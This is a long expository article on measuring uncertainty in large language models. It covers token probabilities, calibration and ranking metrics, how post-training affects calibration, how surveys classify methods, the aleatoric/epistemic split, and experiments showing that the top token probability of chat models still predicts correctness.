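# Uncertainty quantification in large language models: the methods, the surveys and whether simple prompting suffices

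## What does it mean to measure a language model's uncertainty?

Uncertainty quantification gives each prediction a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked on it long before anyone applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their false answers tend to read as smoothly as their true ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) mentions a language-model-based system that invented court cases, for which two lawyers received formal sanctions. A score that marked those cases as likely to be wrong would have given the lawyers a reason to check them.

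Users can't tell from a model's accuracy which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident when it is wrong, so a user can pick out the bad 10%, while the other's errors look just like its correct answers. A confidence score can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the network's internal state, or asking the model how sure it is.

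### From logits to a probability

Inside the network, the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers known as the hidden state. After the last layer, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a matrix converts the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. That raw score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

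$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $V$ is the vocabulary and $L(y; x)$ is the logit of token $y$. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Suppose only four tokens matter, A, B, C and D, and their logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 65.7, so the probabilities are about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

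The largest of the four probabilities, 0.83, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token, the MSP is the probability of the token the user sees. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. A reply of twenty tokens therefore has twenty MSPs, and anyone measuring the uncertainty of the whole reply has to decide which of them to use.

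Multiple-choice questions make it easy to choose which token's probability to measure, since a single letter gives the answer. Plaut and colleagues told chat models to reply with the letter only, searched each reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at that letter. If the search found nothing, they looked for a bare letter or the wording of one of the options. A reply with none of these got an MSP of zero and counted as wrong. Open questions have no single token that gives the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them because they are different strings.

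The 0.83 is the probability that the letter A comes next. The softmax formula does not account for whether A is correct, so only a test against known answers can show whether answers with an MSP of 0.83 are right 83% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can pass such a test in two different ways. It is calibrated if its numbers match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: for every confidence level $p$,

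$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a calibrated score can be no help in judging any single one. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

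The other property is discrimination, which means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of a respondent who assigns 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. The scores rank the answers perfectly, but 99% is far too high for answers that are always wrong. Psychologists have studied the same two properties in people, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses their terms, metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Bad calibration leads users to misread the score, while a score without any discrimination gives them no information about which answers are right.

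Researchers measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a simpler reading:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

where $s$ is the score, $x^{+}$ is a randomly chosen right answer and $x^{-}$ a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer, put your money on the right one having the higher confidence, and the AUROC is how often you win. Guessing wins half the time, so 0.5 (or 50%) is the floor for a useful score.

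For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. No finite test set contains enough answers at exactly 0.8137 to check that level, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of right answers with the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

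A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Every bin lies on the diagonal when calibration is perfect, and overconfidence puts bins below it.

The third measure needs no bins. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

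$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every prediction scores 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues take as the chance level.

### Five answers, three measures

Take five answers with confidence 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.90 (wrong), 0.80 (right) and 0.60 (wrong).

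The AUROC is computed by comparing the score of each of the three right answers with the score of each of the two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer at 0.95 scores higher than both wrong answers. The right answer at 0.90 ties with the wrong one at 0.90 and scores higher than the one at 0.60. The right answer at 0.80 scores higher than only the wrong one at 0.60. The right answer scores higher in four pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

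Mean confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.60, so the answers are overconfident by 0.23 on average. The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. It is 0.23 with a single bin, 0.31 with five bins of equal width and 0.33 with ten, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. Five answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins also affects the ECE in large samples. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each, so comparing ECEs across papers is unreliable.

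The squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.36. Their mean, the Brier score, is about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer. About two thirds of the score comes from the wrong answer at 0.90.

The scores can be rescaled without changing their order, for instance by cubing them, which turns the five numbers into roughly 0.86, 0.73, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.22. Taking the tenth root of each instead moves them all closer to 1. The table shows the results, along with a score that is 0.60 for every answer.

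| Score | Mean confidence (accuracy 0.60) | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Cubed | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Tenth root | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Cubing nearly closes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, while taking the tenth root widens it to 0.38. The Brier score rises and falls with the gap. The AUROC stays at 0.75 throughout because it depends only on how right answers rank against wrong ones, and a rescaling that preserves order leaves those rankings, including ties, unchanged.

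The constant score in the last row has a perfect ECE, although it doesn't distinguish between answers. Its Brier score equals that of the original numbers, which rank the answers to some extent but are overconfident enough to cancel the benefit. Reading only one column of such a table can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

Researchers disagree about which measure matters most. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, put ranking first because they think a score must be informative before its overconfidence is worth correcting. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures ranking, harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, where someone has to act on the score. The choice depends largely on whether the user has labelled answers, meaning answers already marked right or wrong, because these often make calibration easy to fix. Tan, Yang and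 colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, fitted one rescaling parameter to labelled answers from a Llama 3.1 chat model on TriviaQA, which reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.02. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix a bad ranking, however. A user without labelled answers has to rely on the score as given, so its calibration matters a great deal.

Liang and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on predicting correctness and found that more than half (81) report only ranking measures. They also note that some papers present ranking results as calibration.

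### Base models and post-trained models

Calibration also depends on the stage of a model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further on example instructions, human preferences between answers, or tasks that a program can check. This post-training produces the chat or reasoning model that the public uses.

The way base models are trained gives good reason to expect calibrated probabilities from them. The usual loss in text prediction is the negative log-likelihood, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A network that put 0.9 on tokens that turn up 60% of the time would have a higher expected loss than one that put 0.6 on them. But this argument is about next tokens, and it does not guarantee that the probability of an answer matches the chance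 that the answer is right.

A language model's confidence in its answers often matches its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the large ones were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

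Post-training tends to worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model's curve lies close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's departs from it markedly. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern on free-text trivia questions in the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families. They also had the base model score the chat model's answers by the average probability the base model gave to their tokens. The answers, and so the accuracy, stayed the same, but on TriviaQA the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1, from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5. This scoring still left a large error on SQuAD, a harder set of questions, where the ECE for Llama 3.1 fell only from 0.53 to 0.30.

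It is less clear which part of post-training worsens calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example instructions, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated, which suggests that preference training is responsible. But Tan and colleagues tested Olmo 2 after each stage of its post-training and found that every stage made calibration worse. The two groups measured confidence differently, the first over the meanings of answers and the second over their tokens, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

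A large study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite effect. Post-trained Qwen3 models had both lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions. However, the prompt required brief reasoning and a confidence statement in a fixed format, which base models have not learned to supply, and the study averaged its token score over the whole reply instead of taking it from the answer letter. These choices probably explain at least part of the difference, and they make the finding only loosely relevant to the MSP.

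Developers now publish little evidence of how well calibrated their current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

The words "uncertainty" and "confidence" cause trouble of their own. Some authors use them interchangeably, as Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*. Lin and colleagues draw a distinction that is worth keeping. Uncertainty belongs to a question $x$ and describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers $s$. A common measure of the spread is entropy:

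$$U(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x)$$

Confidence belongs to a question together with one particular answer. Its simplest form is the sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$C(x, s) = \prod_{i} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.80 (using natural logarithms) whichever answer the model returns, but the confidence is 0.7 if it returns the first answer and 0.1 if it returns the third. The entropy therefore does little to help a user decide whether to trust the third answer.

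High uncertainty need not mean that the answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible and it is reasonable for a model to split its probability evenly between them. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the question or the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and better training could reduce it. Most methods measure the total of the two. A model can also return the same false answer every time, with almost no spread, which is more dangerous than high uncertainty about a correct answer.

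Kadavath and colleagues built a separate score for each purpose. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model will get a question right before it answers. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK) suits a system deciding where to send a question, and P(True) suits one deciding whether to release an answer it already has. Papers often blur the two purposes by using the spread over answers to judge a single answer. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, confidence in the particular answer predicted whether it was right more reliably than the spread did.

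### What the user can see

Which of these scores a user can compute depends on what the model's provider exposes. With the most restrictive access, the user gets only text. The user can still ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and compare the replies. Methods that use only the returned text are called black-box methods.

Some providers also return token probabilities, a level of access that Liang and colleagues call gray-box. This is enough to compute the MSP and sequence likelihood, but it may not include the logits. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Plaut and colleagues could get only the probabilities through OpenAI's interface. They could therefore test the MSP on those two models, but not a rival score based on the largest logit.

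Full, or white-box, access means having the model's weights. A user can then read the hidden states, train a small classifier on them, or retrain the model. In practice this requires an open-weight model and the hardware to run it. Lin and colleagues say that many language models are too large for most people to run.

The labels for these levels of access vary from paper to paper. Abbasli and colleagues recognise only closed-box and open-box methods and count the use of logits as open-box. Tao and colleagues describe their token-probability score as black-box in one place and mark it as not black-box in another. The order of the levels is clearer than their names. Each step from hidden state to token probabilities to the meaning of the text discards information, according to Liang and colleagues, so a user with deeper access has at least as much to work with. Experiments are needed to determine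 whether a given method extracts anything useful from the extra information.

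## Which methods exist, and how do the surveys sort them?

A user who knows what the provider exposes still has many methods to choose from. A November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues covers 159 papers, and other surveys divide the same field differently. Surveys most often sort methods by the signal behind the score, such as token probabilities or repeated answers. Others sort them by the cause of the uncertainty, how a system uses the score, or where in the network the signal appears.

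### Sorting by signal

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four classes. Token-level methods compute a score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Self-verbalized methods use the confidence the model states in words or as a number. Semantic-similarity methods compare the meanings of several answers to the same question. Mechanistic interpretability methods examine the network's internal states. The survey includes this last class partly in anticipation of future work, since few researchers had yet applied interpretability to uncertainty.

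Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort methods into nearly the same four classes. They add three attributes: whether a method needs one answer or several, what access to the model it needs, and whether it needs training. Methods in the same class can differ on these attributes. For example, probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states) and some attention-based scores both rely on internal states, but only the probes need training.

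Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort the methods differently in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. They put token probabilities and hidden states into a single "latent information" class, since neither is visible in the text. They also separate methods that measure how similar the answers are from methods that first group the answers by meaning.

Each survey's scope leaves gaps. Xia and colleagues exclude calibration and focus on methods that need no extra data or changes to the model, so they say little about probes. Kang and colleagues cover only question answering and leave out interactive agents. Shorinwa and colleagues treat calibration only briefly, and Xia and colleagues criticise their survey for giving so much space to benchmarks and applications that its account of the methods is incomplete.

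The table below combines these schemes. The number of calls is the number needed to produce and score one answer after any training.

| Family | Signal | Access | Model calls | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Gray-box | 1 | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges a proposed answer | Gray-box | 2 | None |
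| Stated confidence, direct prompting | Number or phrase in the reply | Black-box | 1 or 2 | None |
| Stated confidence, after fine-tuning | Number or phrase in the reply | Ability to fine-tune, then black-box | 1 or 2 | Usually |
| Agreement among answers | Similarity of repeated answers | Black-box | Several, often plus a smaller model to compare answers | None |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers over meanings | Gray-box, or black-box if it uses answer counts | Several, plus a model to compare answers | None |
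| Varied questions | Change in the answers when the question is rephrased or clarified | Mostly black-box | Several | None |
| Probes | Hidden states | White-box | 1 | Usually |
| Training-free internal scores | Attention patterns or hidden states | White-box | 1, sometimes several | None, or a few to choose layers |
| Bayesian and ensemble methods | Disagreement among versions of the model | White-box | 1 or more per version | Usually, to train the versions |

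"None" in the last column means that the method produces a score without labels, although recalibrating or testing that score still takes some.

How calls are counted can change how much compute a method appears to need. Kang and colleagues list semantic entropy probes as needing several answers, whereas Liang and colleagues list them as needing a single run. Both are right in a sense, because the repeated answers supply the labels for training the probe, which afterwards needs only one run per question.

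### Sorting by cause

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the source of the uncertainty and by how much computation they need. Input uncertainty arises from an ambiguous prompt, such as "What is the capital of this country?" Reasoning uncertainty builds up over the steps of a long derivation. Parameter uncertainty reflects gaps in what the model learned, and prediction uncertainty is the variation between runs. For computation, the survey separates methods that need a single generation, several generations, several generations plus another model, or fine-tuning.

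The scheme works better as a list of causes of uncertainty than as a way of sorting methods. Of the 35 entries in the overview table, 21 fall under prediction uncertainty alone, and only three address input uncertainty. Ambiguous prompts and missing facts also make answers vary from run to run, so a method that measures this variation picks up those causes too. The table has no entry for simply asking a model how confident it is, which gets only a passing mention in the text.

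### Sorting by use

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys how systems use uncertainty estimates and leaves their measurement to other surveys. It collects methods that use uncertainty while the model is still working, because a score that arrives after the whole answer comes too late to stop an early mistake in a chain of reasoning. In one method for writing code, the model checks its uncertainty at the start of each new line and reasons step by step only if it exceeds a threshold. An agent can call a search engine or question the user when its uncertainty is high. In reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the reward model's uncertainty can discourage the language model from exploiting answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

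These uses change what counts as a good score. Suppose a system generates ten answers to one question and takes a vote weighted by its confidence in each. The score now has to separate right from wrong answers to that question. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that scores with good overall calibration often do this poorly, and that an overconfident score can be more useful if it separates the candidates sharply. An AUROC computed over a whole test set can hide the problem, because a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones will still get a high AUROC.

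### Sorting by location

Liang and colleagues distinguish four stages of a model's computation where uncertainty can be measured, and call them lenses. The first, the structural lens, covers the updates that individual components, such as attention heads, add to the hidden state. The other three cover the hidden state itself, the token probabilities and the distribution over meanings, in that order. Each can be computed from the one before, but not from the one after. For example, the updates add up to the hidden state, but many different sets of updates have the same sum.

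A score based on token probabilities cannot distinguish two hidden states that lead to the same probabilities, even if the states differ in the property of interest. According to Liang and colleagues, token probabilities may therefore not show whether an answer draws on a supplied document or on the model's memory, and detecting this requires tracing the contributions of individual components.

The best place to measure uncertainty varies by question, as two examples from a small Qwen model illustrate. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed on the same wrong result, so the spread over meanings was low. The hidden state was more informative because it lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same stance, so their meanings were more informative. Scores based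 on hidden states usually need labelled answers to train a classifier, while scores based on meanings usually need repeated sampling.

Liang and colleagues place stated confidence at the level of meaning, where the least information remains. However, their ordering only compares signals from the same computation on the same input. When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer it has already given, the model processes a new question and does further computation. The ordering therefore does not imply that the confidence it states is less informative than the token probabilities of the original answer.

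The survey also shows that the field has focused narrowly on predicting correctness, which is the aim of nearly all of the 159 papers. Only 11 test whether an answer is based on the supplied context, and three try to detect questions that are ambiguous or have no valid answer. Even among the 41 methods that use hidden states, 34 predict something about the output.

### One method in several classes

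The surveys use different labels, but they all distinguish methods that need only a model's text output from methods that need more. They also agree that the computation needed for repeated sampling is a major drawback, and that older techniques for measuring uncertainty in neural networks transfer poorly to large language models. They disagree mostly about how to classify particular methods.

The surveys differ most on where to place semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Shorinwa and colleagues discuss it under token-level methods, presumably because the original version weights each group by token probabilities. Xia and colleagues make it the leading example of semantic clustering. Kang and colleagues list it under both token probabilities and output consistency, Liu and colleagues under prediction uncertainty,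 and Liang and colleagues under meaning. A claim that token-level methods do better or worse than sampling methods is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the methods in each group.

The surveys also disagree about how to classify P(True). Xia and colleagues count it as a latent-information method because the score is a token probability. Kang and colleagues call it self-checking, since the model judges its own answer, and mark it as black-box with a single output. That marking is hard to defend, because a user who sees only text could estimate the probability of "True" by asking many times, but could not read it from one reply. Liu and colleagues say P(True) was originally called P(IK), although Kadavath and colleagues defined these as two different scores. Liang and colleagues place P(True) with the token probabilities and P(IK) with the hidden states.

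Conformal prediction takes an existing score and uses it to build a set of answers that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability. Because it relies on another score, it does not fit any of the families in the table. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list it as a method for prediction uncertainty, while Liang and colleagues treat it as a form of post-processing.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

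The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is older than any of these schemes. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature and epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5.

The standard way to separate the two starts from a distribution over the model's parameters. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ the parameters. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ describes how plausible each parameter setting is, given the data. Kang and colleagues give the split as:

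$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\Big[H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]\Big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction over all plausible parameter settings. The expected entropy, labelled aleatoric, is the average of the entropies computed separately for each setting. It is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone knew the right parameters. The mutual information $I$ is the total minus the expected entropy, and it grows as predictions differ more across settings.

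If two equally plausible versions of a model answer a yes-or-no question and both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.693 (using natural logarithms), and so is the expected entropy. The mutual information is zero because the versions agree completely. If one version instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 0.693, but each version has an entropy of only 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is mutual information, which the formula counts as epistemic.

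An ordinary language model has only one setting of $\theta$, so the expected entropy equals the total and the mutual information is zero. All of the model's uncertainty then counts as aleatoric under the formula, even if the model is guessing the birthplace of someone who never appeared in its training data. Sampling more answers does not help, because every sample comes from the same parameters.

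Kang and colleagues also describe a split based on expected loss instead of entropy. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the excess over that minimum. This version needs no distribution over parameters, but it needs the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

### Bayesian and ensemble methods

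Bayes' theorem combines a prior distribution over the parameters with the evidence in the training data to give a posterior distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation places a bell curve around the trained parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself, which takes far more computation.

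Two other techniques are easier to apply. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each run and treats the variation in the output as if it came from different parameter settings. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, and the disagreement between them indicates how uncertain the parameters are.

Shorinwa and colleagues consider full Bayesian networks too computationally demanding to use. Liu and colleagues consider even dropout and ensembles infeasible for large language models, because dropout requires many runs and ensembles require many copies. The objection is much stronger for ensembles. Five copies of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 700 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each copy needs its own training. Dropout needs repeated runs of only one copy, and semantic entropy also needs repeated runs.

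Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise that freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters, known as an adapter. Researchers can train several adapters and use them as an ensemble, or learn a distribution over the parameters of a single adapter. Liu and colleagues say that the Bayesian versions still require significant computation. These methods also capture only a small part of the uncertainty about the model's parameters, because every version shares the same frozen ones. An error learned in the original training is therefore likely to appear in all of them, and they may agree on the wrong answer.

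Bayesian methods and ensembles of separately trained models make up a small part of the surveys. Kang and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty closely tied to hallucination, but the 35 methods in their overview table include neither type.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits language models. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed. Liang and colleagues cite an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman in which two classes overlap on one feature but become separable when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric turns out to be epistemic.

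The question about the capital of "this country" raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues call its uncertainty aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it. But a chatbot can ask which country the user means, and the answer removes the uncertainty. Liang and colleagues report that Kirchhof and colleagues argue the standard definitions contradict each other in interactive settings like this one. Beigi and colleagues propose sorting uncertainty by the stage at which it arises, from pretraining to output.

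A score for total uncertainty is enough for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. Separating the types of uncertainty matters more when choosing a remedy, because retrieval or further training can supply a missing fact, while an ambiguous question needs clarification.

Some methods look for the cause of uncertainty without a distribution over parameters. Kang and colleagues describe one that estimates epistemic uncertainty from how strongly a model's sampled answers depend on one another. Liu and colleagues describe another, in which the model writes several clarifications of a question and answers each version. Mutual information again measures the disagreement, but here the question varies and the parameters stay fixed, so high disagreement points to an ambiguous question. This method needs only the text that the model returns.

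## Does the top token probability still predict correctness after chat training?

Post-training tends to make token probabilities too high, but an overconfident score can still rank right answers above wrong ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had already shown this in older neural networks. It tested the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as an error detector for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for images in 10 classes, 87% for images in 100 classes and 82% for film reviews labelled positive or negative.

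The probabilities themselves were misleading. Misclassified digits had an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 86%, and random noise fed into a digit classifier produced an MSP of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the MSP is a poor direct measure of confidence but a strong baseline for detecting errors. However, their networks were trained on labelled examples of the same task. A chat model has also gone through post-training, which could disturb both the calibration of the MSP and how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

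### Fourteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested whether wrong answers from chat models still come with lower MSPs. They used 12 open-weight models from the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The questions came from five multiple-choice datasets:

- ARC-Challenge, on school science
- HellaSwag, on choosing a sensible continuation of a text
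- MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- WinoGrande, on which of two people or things a sentence refers to

Each model answered 21,407 questions under two prompt wordings, which gave almost 600,000 replies. Both prompts asked for only the answer letter and gave no worked examples. The search for the answer letter failed in 0.3% of replies, mostly from weaker models. Falcon 7B needed a small change to its prompt because it often replied with only a period, and these obviously wrong replies made its errors far too easy to detect.

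The MSPs were overconfident for most models, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, with a p-value of 0.47, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

The ranking was much better. The researchers computed an AUROC for every combination of model, dataset and prompt, and tested whether each was better than chance, using a significance threshold of 0.0001. For the ten most accurate models, the MSP beat chance in 99 of 100 tests. The one failure was SOLAR on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset. For the other four models (the two Falcons and the two smaller Llama 2 models), it did so in only 20 of 40.

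AUROC also rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Average AUROC ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The two prompt wordings gave similar results. Plaut and colleagues predicted that, as long as developers keep fine-tuning in the same way, more capable models will have MSPs that better predict correctness but are no better calibrated.

They also tested the largest logit, the raw score before softmax, on the 12 open-weight models. It beat chance in 78 of 80 tests for the eight stronger models and 15 of 40 for the other four. Its average AUROC was lower than the MSP's for ten of the 12 models, with a large gap for Llama 3 70B (72.6% against 81.7%). The main exception was SOLAR, with 65.2% for the logit and 59.9% for the MSP. Unlike the MSP, the largest logit does not reflect how close the other options' scores were.

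### Abstaining when the probability is low

A ranking is useful if it lets a model withhold its worst answers. In a second experiment, Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and took away either one or two points for a wrong answer. The model abstained whenever its MSP fell below a threshold, which they set to the value that scored best on 20 random questions with known answers. The table gives points per 100 questions for half the models.

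| Model | Accuracy (%) | MSP AUROC (%) | Error costs 1: always answering | Error costs 1: with abstention | Error costs 2: always answering | Error costs 2: with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1 | 66.8 | 4.2 | 14.5 | −43.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
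| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The largest gains are the least informative. Falcon 7B improved by 110 points under the heavier penalty by abstaining on 95% of the questions. It would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on all of them, so its gain is almost no evidence that the MSP predicts correctness.

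GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral make a fairer comparison because their accuracy is similar. When each wrong answer lost two points, abstaining raised the score by 25 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 9 for Mixtral, whose MSP is much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

Strong models gained little when each wrong answer lost one point. Under that rule, withholding an answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, and a model that gets 87% of questions right has few such answers. GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.3 points, out of the 13 it could have gained by abstaining on only its wrong answers. Using half of all the questions to set the threshold, instead of 20 questions, raised the gain only to 0.6, so the small number of labeled questions was not the main obstacle. When each wrong answer loses two points, abstaining raises the expected score on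 any answer with less than a two-thirds chance of being right. More answers meet that condition, and GPT-4 Turbo gained 5.2 points.

Twenty labels were still so few that abstention sometimes lowered a model's score on a single dataset, though never its average over the datasets. With a one-point penalty for errors, Mistral 7B fell from 41.9 to 35.2 on ARC-Challenge and Yi 34B from 51.0 to 46.6 on HellaSwag. With only ten labelled questions, GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing under either penalty.

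### How far the result reaches

Passing 99 of 100 tests shows that the MSP carries some information, but not that it carries enough to be useful. With thousands of questions, even a tiny advantage over guessing is statistically significant. Mixtral, for example, passed both of its tests on WinoGrande with an average AUROC of 53.7%, which would barely help someone decide which answers to check.

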